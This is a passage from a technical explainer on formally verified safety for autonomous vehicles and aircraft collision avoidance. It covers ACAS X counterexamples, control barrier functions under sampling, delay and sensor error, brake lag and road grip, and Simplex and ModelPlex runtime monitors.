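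The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 table entries. The team counted an entry as a counterexample if its advice lay outside the safe region while some other advice would have been inside. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 15.2 billion entries (2.3 percent) were counterexamples, and with no delay 15.6 billion (2.4 percent) were. The remaining 97.7 percent includes situations in which no available advice was provably safe, so it is not a safety score. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a longer follow-up by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), also limits this check to the roughly 196 billion entries where the previous output was "clear of conflict". Of those, 14.8 to 15.5 billion, or nearly 8 percent, were counterexamples.

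Some of the advice would cause the event it is supposed to prevent. In one case from the 2016 paper, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft per second, so they pass each other after 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft per minute. If neither changes course, the pilot's aircraft passes about 560 ft above the intruder. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who complies at once levels off after gaining roughly 70 ft, and the intruder descends 500 ft and passes about 30 ft overhead.

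In other entries the table gives no advice when it should. In one, the aircraft are 17,500 ft apart and closing at 2,350 ft per second, so they would cover that distance in about 7 seconds. If advice comes one second later, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to respond can be too late.

But many counterexamples were harmless. The tables often start with mild advice and strengthen it later, whereas the first proof assumed that the pilot follows the initial advice forever. In tests, the full system resolved many encounters with later advice. The team therefore proved a second set of regions, called safeable, in which the first advice only has to leave enough time for a second one to prevent the near collision. Depending on the assumed delays and accelerations, this left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14 percent of all entries. In one of them, the table tells a pilot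 descending at 2,000 ft per minute to maintain the descent. Even the strongest descent the system can request, 2,500 ft per minute, is too slow to get clear, but an immediate climb would have worked.

The developers traced the "do not climb" fault in the 2015 paper largely to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally, and began to improve that part of the system. They had independently found the similar case in the 2016 paper through simulation and were correcting it in a later revision. The counterexamples also became stress tests for the full system. Jeannin and colleagues proposed building the safe regions into ACAS X, either in the optimisation or as a check on the final advice.

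These results do not prove that ACAS X is safe. The comparison covered only the table's grid points, but the system interpolates between them in flight, and the best advice between points can differ from the advice at every surrounding point. The comparison also omitted the corrections that ACAS X makes for nearby ground or for coordination with other equipped aircraft, and it assumed exact positions and an intruder that flies straight. Conversely, a counterexample may be harmless even if no further advice follows, because the regions are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

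Later proofs removed part of the restriction on the intruder. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently. They prove that a pilot who receives advice from a safe region can always avoid a near collision, whatever the intruder does within fixed limits. The intruder may change its vertical speed in all three kinds of model they study, including the one with follow-up advice, but it may turn only in the simplest kind, where one piece of advice applies indefinitely. The limits are necessary because no strategy can escape an intruder that is more manoeuvrable and trying to collide.

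For ACAS Xu, the drone version, researchers have focused on the tables and compressed copies of them. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) adapted the safe-region method to check neural networks that replace the bulky tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, instead compressed the tables into decision graphs that return the original advice for every entry. They proved that every entry yields exactly one piece of advice. Because the copy is exact, it can be used to answer such questions about the tables, but it also preserves any bad advice they contain.

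### What three remedies can detect

The easiest remedy is to check that the assumptions can be satisfied. Selvaraj and colleagues describe a formula for this, `init → ⟨env; aux; ctrl; plant⟩ guarantee`, where the angle brackets mean "after at least one run". The formula is true if, from any permitted start, some complete round of perception, driving program, safety controller and motion ends safely. If the tests within a round contradict each other, the formula is false, which exposes the error. But the formula is an if-then statement, so it is also true when the starting conditions conflict, as with the robot that is both 10 m and 5 m from the wall. To rule that out, someone must also find a concrete starting state that meets the conditions.

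Even then, a model needs only one harmless run to pass. The robot without a stop option passes because it can complete a round from 3 m away, and both faulty car models pass too. The check can therefore detect a model in which nothing happens, but not one that has lost only its dangerous runs.

A proof of progress goes further by showing that, from every state the invariant allows, the controller has a permitted action and time can then pass. The robot without a stop option fails this requirement 3 cm from the wall, because its only test blocks it there. The robot whose motion must end at the wall fails it on reaching the wall. A stronger goal, such as reaching some positive speed, would have exposed the car that never leaves its starting position.

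In ACAS X, the first model always lets the system keep its current advice, so the system always has an option. For the model with follow-up advice, Jeannin and colleagues argued in 2016 that the system would always have a next piece of advice, but they had not yet proved it formally.

A progress proof can still pass the exploiting controller if the proof may choose the obstacle's next position, because the obstacle can then always be moved out of the way. The remedy is to decide explicitly who makes each choice. Cleaveland and colleagues let the pilot's opponent in the game choose the advice. If the pilot's side had chosen, the theorem would have shown only that some advice in the safe region works, but ACAS X might issue any advice in that region.

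Neither remedy compares the model with the world, so neither catches a wrong braking rate or a missing road user. Finding such errors takes an independent review of the specification, preferably by people who build their own model. Jeannin and colleagues did this for ACAS X, and Crisafulli and colleagues did something similar when they rebuilt the RSS proof and found a step that did not hold. A second model can also reveal that two descriptions of the same system are inconsistent, as the specification and the simulator were in a highway-driving study (see the section on neural controllers).

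Independent reviewers cannot find an error that both models share. The ACAS X comparison took all positions as exact, so it could not have revealed advice that fails when the sensors are slightly wrong. Reviewers can at least systematically check whether each assumption that applies in every round would still hold just after the controller takes the riskiest action its test permits. In the car's numerical example, that action is to accelerate at 2 m/s² for the full second, which brings the car to the obstacle at 2 m/s with no room to stop.

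## Sampling, delay, sensor error and imperfect brakes

The corridor robot's test, d ≥ εV, allows for the time between controller runs. Many control laws have proofs that ignore this time and assume that the controller always has the vehicle's exact state and that motors and brakes respond instantly. As *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes, such guarantees depend on the controller computing and applying commands continuously. A computer instead reads its sensors, calculates a command and applies it until the next run.

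### Control barrier functions

Engineers often write continuous-time safety laws with a control barrier function. The designer chooses a function h of the vehicle's state x, which includes distances and speeds, and defines the safe set as all states where h(x) ≥ 0. For the corridor robot, h can be the distance d, and for a car following another, it can be the actual gap minus the required gap.

The controller must then limit how fast h falls:

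`ḣ ≥ −γh`

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and γ is a positive constant the designer picks. The value of h may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall approaches 0 as h does. If the condition holds at every instant, h falls no faster than the exponential curve h(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches 0, so a vehicle that starts in the safe set stays there.

*Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) uses this condition to correct an ordinary driving program. The driving program proposes a command, which may be unsafe. A quadratic program, a small optimisation problem, then finds the permitted command with the smallest squared difference from the proposal, so a safe proposal passes through unchanged. Safety is a hard constraint, and it overrides comfort and the driver's preferred speed when they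 conflict.

For the corridor robot, ḣ = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γd, and the corrected speed is the smaller of the requested speed and γd. A faster robot than the original might have a top speed of 2 m/s, a controller that runs every 0.1 s, and a γ of 15 per second. At 1 m from the wall, its limit is 15 m/s and has no effect. At 10 cm, the limit is 1.5 m/s.

### What happens between samples

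At 1.5 m/s, the robot covers 10 cm in 67 milliseconds and hits the wall before the controller runs again. The condition held when the controller checked it. A moment later, the robot was too close to the wall for 1.5 m/s, but the motor kept running at the old setting.

If the controller runs every T seconds, a robot moving at the speed limit γd covers a fraction γT of its remaining distance in each interval. It stays out of the wall only if γT is at most 1, and here it is 1.5. With γ = 5 the robot would be safe, even though it would still exceed the limit between samples. Obeying the limit is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so exceeding it briefly need not cause a collision.

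Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, simulated a wheeled robot that had to get around a circular obstacle and reach a target within 5 seconds. With sampling every 0.1 s, the standard barrier condition let the robot cross the obstacle's edge if its initial heading was straight at the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side.

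*Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) warns that requiring h to be non-negative only at each sample permits brief violations between samples. For example, a robot could be in front of a thin post at one sample and past it at the next, having hit it in between.

One remedy is to bound how quickly ḣ itself can fall. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive a condition that the controller needs to check only at the samples. In its least strict form it is:

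`ḣ ≥ −h/T + ½MT`

M is the fastest rate at which ḣ can decrease before the next sample. The proof is short. At a time τ after the sample, h is at least h + τḣ − ½Mτ², with h and ḣ measured at the sample. Substituting the condition gives at least

`(1 − τ/T)·h + ½Mτ(T − τ)`

and neither part is negative while τ is between 0 and T. The extra term ½MT is the sampling margin.

The corridor robot's speed is constant between samples, so M is 0 and the condition reduces to d ≥ vT. At top speed, this is the original test, d ≥ εV. The stationary car from the faulty-controller example gives another check. Let h be its distance to the obstacle minus its braking distance, v²/(2b). With T = 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 3 m/s², M is 2 + 2²/3 = 3.33 m/s². The car is at rest, so ḣ is 0, and the condition requires h ≥ ½ × 3.33 × 1² = 1.67 m. This matches the distance derived separately for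 the corrected safety controller.

The choice of bound matters a great deal. Breeden and colleagues compared several for a simulated robot avoiding an obstacle of radius 10, and calculated how much of the safe set each one makes unusable:

| Bound on change between samples | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method: discrepancies may grow exponentially | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
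| Farthest the state can move in one interval | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Fastest fall of ḣ (the condition above) | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

All three margins guarantee safety, but at T = 0.1 the earlier method's margin would keep the robot far from the obstacle. Sampling ten times as often shrinks the second margin tenfold and the third a hundredfold. In another simulation, with a passage 0.3 units wide, only the controllers that used the third margin got the robot through.

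A margin can also leave the controller with no permitted command. Liu and colleagues add a similar term, and their robot stayed out of the obstacle. But in all four starting directions they tested, the safety margin or the deadline for reaching the target eventually ruled out every command. They therefore let the controller aim for a smaller positive h at the next sample when no command is otherwise permitted. The relaxed controller reached the target from all four directions, and the safety proof still holds because the relaxed value never goes below 0.

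Instead of adding a margin, a designer can limit the sampling interval. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) gives an explicit maximum interval for a robot that controls its acceleration near obstacles moving at constant velocity. The maximum depends on two constants that have the same role as γ. Larger constants let the robot approach obstacles more aggressively, but the controller then has to run more often. The maximum interval is 0.62 s when both constants are 1 per second and 0.062 s when both are 10 per second.

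### A new threshold for the corridor robot

So far, the controller has received exact and current measurements. Now suppose that each reading is up to 0.05 s old when the controller uses it and up to 0.1 m wrong. For the robot with a top speed of 2 m/s and a run every 0.1 s, the distance below which it must stop doubles:

| What the threshold allows for | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel until the next run | 2 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.2 m |
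| Travel since the measurement | 2 m/s × 0.05 s | 0.1 m |
| Error in the measurement | given | 0.1 m |
| New threshold | | 0.4 m |

The terms add up because their worst cases can coincide. Suppose the sensor reports 0.4 m when the wall is really 0.3 m away. By the time the controller uses the reading, the robot has moved to within 0.2 m of the wall. The 0.4 m reading passes the test, so the robot drives at full speed for 0.1 s and touches the wall just as the controller runs again. Under the old threshold of 0.2 m, the robot could already be touching the wall when the controller commanded it to keep driving.

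The allowance reduces the usable space. Depending on the errors, the robot may stop anywhere from 0 to 0.5 m from the wall. The 0.5 m case comes from a fresh reading that is 0.1 m too short. A designer can recover some of the space by recording the time of each measurement and subtracting the distance the robot has actually travelled since then, which is less than 0.1 m if it was moving slowly.

The new threshold is still sufficient only if the robot stops instantly. If the brakes take 0.1 s to respond, the robot travels another 0.2 m. If they then slow it at 4 m/s², it travels another 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m before stopping. The threshold is now 1.1 m, more than five times the original 0.2 m. Rounding in the processor's arithmetic adds one more error, normally far smaller than these.

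### Late computations

All these calculations need a value of ε that the real system never exceeds. Much of it comes from the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the control program can take on a particular processor, whatever its inputs. This time is hard to determine on modern chips because an instruction may take a few clock cycles if its data are in the processor's fast cache memory and hundreds if they are not, and because other programs compete for the same processor. Engineers either analyse the machine code against a model of the chip or time many runs, which shows only the longest run that occurred during the test. The original corridor robot's ε of 220 milliseconds came from timing runs.

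When a control task misses its deadline, the last command may stay in effect, as *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) assumes. Each consecutive miss then adds εV, or 0.2 m, to the corridor robot's stopping threshold, so tolerating two misses in a row would raise it from 0.4 m to 0.8 m.

The same reasoning shows how many misses the barrier rule v ≤ γd can tolerate when measurements are exact. After n consecutive misses, the robot has driven on one command for (n + 1)T seconds, so γ(n + 1)T must not exceed 1. With T = 0.1 s, a controller with γ = 2 per second tolerates four misses in a row, one with γ = 5 tolerates one, and one with γ = 10 tolerates none. The number of tolerable misses depends on the vehicle and on how aggressively the controller acts.

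Real-time engineers describe limited lateness with a weakly-hard constraint, written (m, K), which allows at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive periods. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool that checks whether a system remains safe under such a constraint. For the corridor robot, only the longest streak of misses matters, because each time the controller finishes on time, it makes a new decision that is safe by itself. In lane keeping, even misses that are spaced apart can add up, because a miss can leave the car slightly off course and the next may come before the controller has corrected it. The fault-tolerance paper proposes finding the worst pattern by trying them all, which is practical when m and K are small. For example, a limit of two misses in ten periods allows only 56 patterns.

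Many published results concern stability, meaning that deviations eventually die out. A stable car can still leave its lane before returning to the centre, so a stability proof doesn't replace a safety proof. How the system handles a late result also matters. According to *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021), some earlier results for lost network messages don't carry over to computations that finish late. A lost message leaves the old command in place, whereas a late computation replaces it with a command based on an old measurement.

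### Bounded measurement errors

In the corridor, the controller can handle measurement error by subtracting 0.1 m. In most vehicles, an error in position or speed also affects the calculated rate of change of h and the predicted effect of a command. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) treats a wrong estimate as a wrong command, since a controller with bad information sends a different command from the one it would have sent with accurate information.

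They add a term to the barrier condition that depends on how strongly the command affects h. In the version they recommend to readers in a hurry, the designer sets two positive constants, p and q. If commands are wrong by at most p, h never falls below 0. If they are wrong by a larger amount δ, h can become negative, but it never falls below

`−(δ − p)²/(4qγ)`

For a corridor robot with γ = 5 and p = q = 0.1, whose motor runs up to δ = 0.3 m/s too fast, the limit is h = −0.02 m. The robot could end up 2 cm past the line where h = 0, so the designer should draw that line at least 2 cm in front of the wall. The controller works without knowing δ, but the designer needs it to calculate this margin. The proof also assumes continuous control and, in its simplest form, commands of unlimited strength, and in this example the robot has to be able to reverse.

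In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) measured the effect of such errors on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. That estimate understated the distance travelled by up to 18 percent, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. An external camera system recorded the true position.

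With a standard barrier function, the robot kept clear of the obstacles in 7 of 10 runs. It entered the forbidden zone around the first obstacle once and around the second twice. With a controller that allowed for error in the position estimate, it kept clear in all 10. Ten runs per controller is a small sample, but the recorded paths show why the standard controller failed. At the first obstacle, sideways error put the robot's estimated position on the wrong side, so the controller corrected too little. By the second, the robot had walked much farther than estimated.

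The successful controller has no formal guarantee, because a neural network sets its safety margin. The team also gave the controller error limits that covered both the added 15 cm and the growing drift, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the real error exceeds those limits.

Rober and colleagues also developed a version without a neural network. After choosing a command, it can calculate whether that command is safe for every position within the error limit. Requiring a controller to choose only commands that pass this test can make it indecisive. If the robot might be slightly left or right of an obstacle's centre, some possible positions call for a left turn and others for a right turn.

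Allowing for sensor error also takes computing time. In simulations of a small drone, the standard method needed 0.47 milliseconds per step on a desktop computer, while a method that protects against every possible position needed 45 milliseconds. The slower method had no safety violations at an error level where the standard one failed in 17.7 percent of runs. But 45 milliseconds is nearly half of the corridor robot's 0.1 s cycle, so handling sensor error better could require a larger ε.

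### Objects that perception misses

An error bound applies when the sensor detects the right object but measures its position somewhat wrong. If a laser beam passes through a glass door, the sensor may instead report the distance to the wall 5 m behind it. That reading could be accurate to a centimetre for the wall and still be useless for avoiding the door. To cover this case, the bound would have to equal the sensor's full range, and the robot would never move.

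If perception loses a stationary object for two cycles and the controller keeps the object's last known position, the effect resembles two missed deadlines, and the same extra distance covers it. Extra distance doesn't help if perception never detects the object. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia point to well-documented failures of autonomous vehicles on the road in which the evidence implicates machine-learning perception. They also consider it very difficult, and possibly impossible, to verify that large perception models will behave safely in use.

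The RSS paper claims that perception with its sensor-voting scheme rarely fails, rather than that perception error always stays within a bound, so the resulting guarantee for the vehicle is also probabilistic.

### Brakes that respond late

Safety proofs usually assume that the controller sets acceleration directly. Experiments with a full-size truck show that this assumption can be far from true. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a truck that had to keep a safe distance while the vehicle ahead braked hard. The researchers fed the truck's controller the same recording of the lead vehicle in each run to make the runs comparable, and judged safety by calculating h from the data.

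The barrier controller kept h above 0 in simulation but consistently failed to on the real truck. The engine and brakes lagged behind the commands, and the actual acceleration differed from the commanded one by up to about 4 m/s², which is as much as the gentle braking rate in the RSS example. The researchers then redesigned the controller for errors of up to 4.5 m/s².

This kind of protection can make a vehicle overcautious. In earlier simulations, *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) found that one robust setting preserved the safety margin but made the truck leave larger gaps even at constant speed, which would probably lead other drivers to cut in. Both papers therefore use an adjustable term that adds most of its protection when the truck is close to the safety limit.

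If the delay is known, the controller can compensate for it. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car travelling at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another travelling at 14 m/s, with a delay of 1.2 s between command and response. A controller that did not account for the delay violated both the safe distance and the limit on acceleration and braking. The improved controller kept within both limits. It used the commands it had already sent to calculate the car's state 1.2 s ahead, and applied the barrier condition to that future state.

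When the controller assumed a delay of 0.6 s instead of 1.2 s, the car again came too close. An extra margin restored safety in the simulation. Prediction can't change what happens in the first 1.2 s, when the car carries out commands already sent to the brakes, so the proof has to assume that the car is safe throughout that period.

### Roads with less grip

Braking harder can compensate for a brake that responds late, but not for a tyre that has reached its grip limit. If the controller requests 6 m/s² on a road that allows only 2 m/s², the car will slow at 2 m/s² at most. This limits robust barrier functions, because they often handle errors by commanding a stronger response.

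Xu and colleagues set fixed braking limits in their cruise-control model. For comfort, they suggest 0.2 or 0.3 g (about 2 to 3 m/s²), well below what a car can normally achieve. This margin lets the car brake at the rate the proof assumes on a wet road, but on ice the tyres may not have enough grip to do so.

In the RSS example, the rear car relies on braking at 4 m/s². If snow limits both cars to 2 m/s², the rear car's braking distance from 27 m/s doubles from 91 to 182 m, yet the required gap to the front car falls from 78 to 52 m, because the front car can't brake hard either. The danger comes from unequal grip. If the front car is on a cleared stretch and can still brake at 8 m/s², the required gap rises to 169 m.

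The outcome is even worse with a stationary obstacle. The formula for a front car that stops dead gives a safe distance of 117 m, but on snow the car needs 208 m to stop. If it starts 117 m away, it hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s (69 km/h), even with its brakes fully applied throughout.

Fremont and colleagues make the general point that verification can guarantee safety only within specified operating conditions. Road grip has to be one of those conditions, and the car must detect when the road no longer meets it. That is difficult during gentle driving, because a tyre behaves much the same on ice as on dry asphalt until the driver or controller needs more grip than the ice can provide.

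## Monitors that check each control decision against the proved model

The corridor proof and the RSS proofs cover a control envelope, and the driving program can take any action inside it. Developers change control software throughout a project, and they would have to redo a proof about one particular program after every change.

Developers still have to show that the program on the vehicle stays inside the envelope. Strauss and Mitsch did this once and for all for their car-following rule, using a refinement proof. That works for a short rule, but a driving program full of learned components is usually too complicated for such a proof. Refinement also covers only the software. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that nobody can prove that the real physical system refines a model, because nobody knows that system exactly.

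The alternative is to check each decision while the vehicle drives. A small program called a monitor compares each command with the envelope before the command reaches the motors. The disadvantage is that the monitor catches a mistake only on the road, where a fallback has to take over at once.

### Simplex: an untrusted controller with a trusted substitute

The standard arrangement for this is Simplex, which Sha originated. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a team has verified a slow sorting program and also has a fast one that is too complex to verify. It can safely use the fast program if a small verified component allows that program only to rearrange the list, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

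Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether a simple, trusted fallback controller could still recover the vehicle after the command. If it could, the untrusted controller keeps control, and otherwise the fallback takes over. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses the older, simpler control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

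The untrusted controller can be anything, including a neural network, as long as it cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback or keep them from running on time. The fallback can be much less capable than the untrusted controller, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. The switching rule is the difficult part, and engineers have to design it for each use case, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). If that rule contains a mistake, the system is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

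### Turning the corridor model into a test

ModelPlex, a feature of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives the rule from the proved model. It compares the state before a decision (d, v, t) with the state after it (d⁺, v⁺, t⁺) and tests whether the model's controller could have made that change. For the corridor robot, the logic expresses this as:

`⟨ctrl⟩ (d⁺ = d ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ t⁺ = t ∧ t ≤ ε)`

In words, at least one run of the model's controller ends with exactly the values that the real program produced, and the motion can then begin. A processor cannot evaluate this directly, because the formula contains a program with free choices in it. ModelPlex removes the program piece by piece, using the rules of the logic:

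| Part of the model | What it becomes |
|---|---|
| The choice between driving and stopping | "or" (∨) |
| The test `?d ≥ εV` before driving | d ≥ εV |
| Any speed between 0 and V | 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V |
| Stopping, `v := 0` | v⁺ = 0 |
| Resetting the clock, with motion only while t ≤ ε | t⁺ = 0 and 0 ≤ ε |
| No command that changes d | d⁺ = d |

The third row contains the only real trick. The model allows "some speed", but the monitor already knows which speed the program chose, so it can put v⁺ in place of the unknown. With one more condition, that the top speed is not negative, Bohrer and colleagues obtain a test equivalent to this one:

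`d⁺ = d ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0 ∧ (v⁺ = 0 ∨ (0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V ∧ d ≥ εV))`

The resulting monitor only compares numbers. Each step of its derivation is a proof step, so the safety theorem covers any decision that passes the monitor. Mitsch and Platzer generated such monitors automatically for earlier models of cruise control, speed limits, train control and a ground robot.

With the hobby robot's values, εV is 5.5 cm. If the wall is 40 cm away and the program requests 20 cm per second, the monitor accepts the command because the distance is more than 5.5 cm and the speed is between 0 and 25 cm per second. If the wall is 5 cm away and the program requests 25 cm per second, the driving half of the formula fails because 5 is less than 5.5, and the stopping half fails because the requested speed is not 0. The monitor rejects the command and the fallback sets the speed to 0, which passes at any distance.

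Checking the derived formula catches a bad command before the robot executes it. Monitoring the safety condition d ≥ 0 itself might seem simpler, but that condition fails only after the robot has hit the wall.

On the real robot, the fallback took over from the faulty controller B about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm away. In simulation, B jumped to full speed about 50 cm from the wall. Full speed at that distance is inside the envelope, so the monitor did not intervene until just before the distance became unsafe. The monitor only enforces the envelope, so it does not catch bugs that keep the controller inside it.

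If a model is more cautious than necessary, its monitor will be too. Suppose the program requests 1 cm per second at 5 cm from the wall. The monitor rejects the command, even though the robot would move only 2.2 mm before the next decision, because the model compares the distance to the wall with how far the robot could travel at top speed, not at the requested speed. To let the robot creep up to walls, a designer has to prove a model that tests d ≥ εv⁺ instead.

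### Comparing measured motion with the assumed physics

The controller monitor cannot detect a wall that moves, because it looks only at the decision. A second monitor, the plant monitor, therefore runs after the next sensor reading. In the model, the distance should now be exactly d − vt⁺, but real measurements always deviate slightly and an exact comparison would keep raising alarms. Bohrer and colleagues use the weaker condition that the safety proof actually needs, which is the invariant for the time between controller runs:

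`0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)`

A robot 6 cm from the wall and moving towards it at 25 cm per second should be 1 cm away after 0.2 seconds. The monitor requires a distance of at least 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 cm. If somebody has pushed the wall 0.8 cm closer, the sensor reports 0.2 cm and the check fails. A control cycle of 0.3 seconds would also fail the check, whatever the distance.

The check is very lenient far from the wall. A robot that starts 40 cm away and drives towards the wall at 20 cm per second for 0.2 seconds should end up at 36 cm, but the monitor accepts any reading of 0.4 cm or more. This is sound because the next decision starts from the new distance. Bohrer and colleagues suggest that the absence of excessive alarms helps to validate the model, but with a condition this loose, their absence is weak evidence that the equations describe the motion well.

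When the controller monitor rejects a command, the fallback replaces it with an action inside the proved model, so the guarantee still holds. When the plant monitor fires, however, something has happened that the model excludes, and the theorem no longer covers what follows. Stopping is still sensible, but it cannot prevent a collision if a wall keeps moving toward the vehicle. The corridor software then leaves its control loop and hands over to unverified recovery code. The guarantee can resume only from a later state that meets the proof's starting conditions.

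The plant monitor also detects a deviation only after it has happened. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks a command in advance against every deviation up to a stated limit. For example, if the robot's motors may run up to 5 cm per second faster than commanded, a full-speed command needs 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 cm of room instead of 5.5 cm. Someone has to supply the limit, because without one the physical system could do anything between two measurements and no guarantee would be possible.

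All of these checks rely on sensor data. In the case of the glass door, the wall behind it approaches at the expected rate, so neither monitor reports a violation before the robot hits the glass. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to uncertain measurements, but that does not help with an object the sensor misses.

### A simulated car that follows waypoints

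Bohrer and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes. A planner supplies waypoints, each with a range of permitted speeds, and straight lines or circular arcs connect them. No real car follows these paths exactly, so the model widens each one into a band. The proof shows that a car obeying the model stays in its band and reaches each waypoint at a permitted speed. The planner is responsible for ensuring that the band is free of obstacles.

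The controller's test predicts whether the car can still slow down in time. On a straight stretch, a car at speed v that is above the waypoint's limit v_h may choose acceleration a if the waypoint is at least this far away:

`vT + ½aT² + ((v + aT)² − v_h²)/(2B) + tolerance`

T is the longest time between decisions, B is the braking rate, and the tolerance sets the width of the band. As in the RSS formula, the distance includes travel until the next decision and then braking, but here the car brakes only down to the speed limit. For a car holding 10 m/s, with T = 0.1 s, B = 4 m/s², a limit of 5 m/s and a tolerance of 1 m, the distance is 1 + 9.4 + 1 = 11.4 m. If the car is any closer, the monitor rejects a command to hold 10 m/s. In curves, the formula scales the distance up because the inner edge of the band is shorter than the outer one.

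The experiments used AirSim, a simulator whose physics the team had not written and did not know in full. One steering program, called bang-bang, switched between hard left and hard right. Another, called PD, corrected in proportion to the car's errors in position and heading, and the team ran it in three versions tuned for different speeds. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The table gives the slowest and fastest PD versions, with the failure rate of each monitor:

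| Track | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Controller monitor | Plant monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Bang-bang | 4.3 | 0.5% | 36.8% |
| | PD, slow | 6.3 | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| | PD, fast | 12.6 | 0.2% | 14% |
| | Human | 9.9 | 1.1% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Bang-bang | 3.8 | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| | PD, slow | 4.0 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| | PD, fast | 4.7 | 4.7% | 11% |
| | Human | 9.7 | 3.6% | 21.1% |
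| Clover | Bang-bang | did not finish | – | – |
| | PD, slow | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| | PD, fast | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| | Human | 28.9 | 0.3% | 48% |

The car violated the model's assumed physics, which counts as a plant failure, more often when it drove faster. On the rectangle, the fast PD version drove twice as fast as the slow one and had violations 14 percent of the time instead of 8. In the tight turns, driving 19 percent faster nearly tripled the rate. Rough steering also increased violations, since the bang-bang program was the slowest on both tracks and still had far more plant failures than PD.

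Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That conclusion holds for the PD versions on the two slower tracks. On the clover, which has wide, fast curves, their motion violated the model in two thirds of cases, so the theorem mostly does not explain the safe outcome seen there in simulation. AirSim also did not simulate sensor errors, and the 1 m tolerance made no allowance for them. The figures for human drivers suggest that a plant alarm is often harmless, because it may mean only that the car left a narrow band.

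### When the fallback is a problem

If a car's monitor ran ten times a second and rejected only 0.1 percent of control decisions, it would trigger an emergency braking command every 100 seconds on average, which is dangerous with traffic close behind. Developers can reduce rejections by proving that a wider envelope is safe, or by building the envelope's limits into the main controller so that it rarely requests anything outside them.

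Engineers cannot simply make the monitor intervene later. The guarantee holds only if the fallback's action passes the monitor in every state that the invariant allows. A car that relies on braking must therefore never enter a state from which it could not stop, so the monitor has to intervene while the car still appears safe, and some of those interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the limiting factor as how well engineers know the set of states from which the fallback can recover. If they underestimate the set, the car brakes needlessly, and if they overestimate it, the fallback takes over too late.

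Stopping may also be the wrong thing to do. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the 777's secondary controller must be able to fly it, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is unsafe. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* therefore uses goal-aware RSS as the safe mode, with a fallback that carries out the proper response for each stage of pulling over.

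In the last stage, the car is already on the hard shoulder and must stop at a given point. The untrusted controller may keep control only if the car could still brake comfortably to a stop before that point after two more cycles of full acceleration. The check allows for two cycles because the untrusted controller still drives the cycle in which the check takes place, and leaving it in charge commits the car to another. For a car at 10 m/s with cycles of 0.1 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and braking at 4 m/s², the switch comes 15.6 m before the stopping point, compared with a bare braking distance of 12.5 m. The researchers found this condition by attempting the proof and seeing what was missing. Their model assumes exact perception and surrounding cars that hold a constant speed, so the safe mode is proved only under those conditions.

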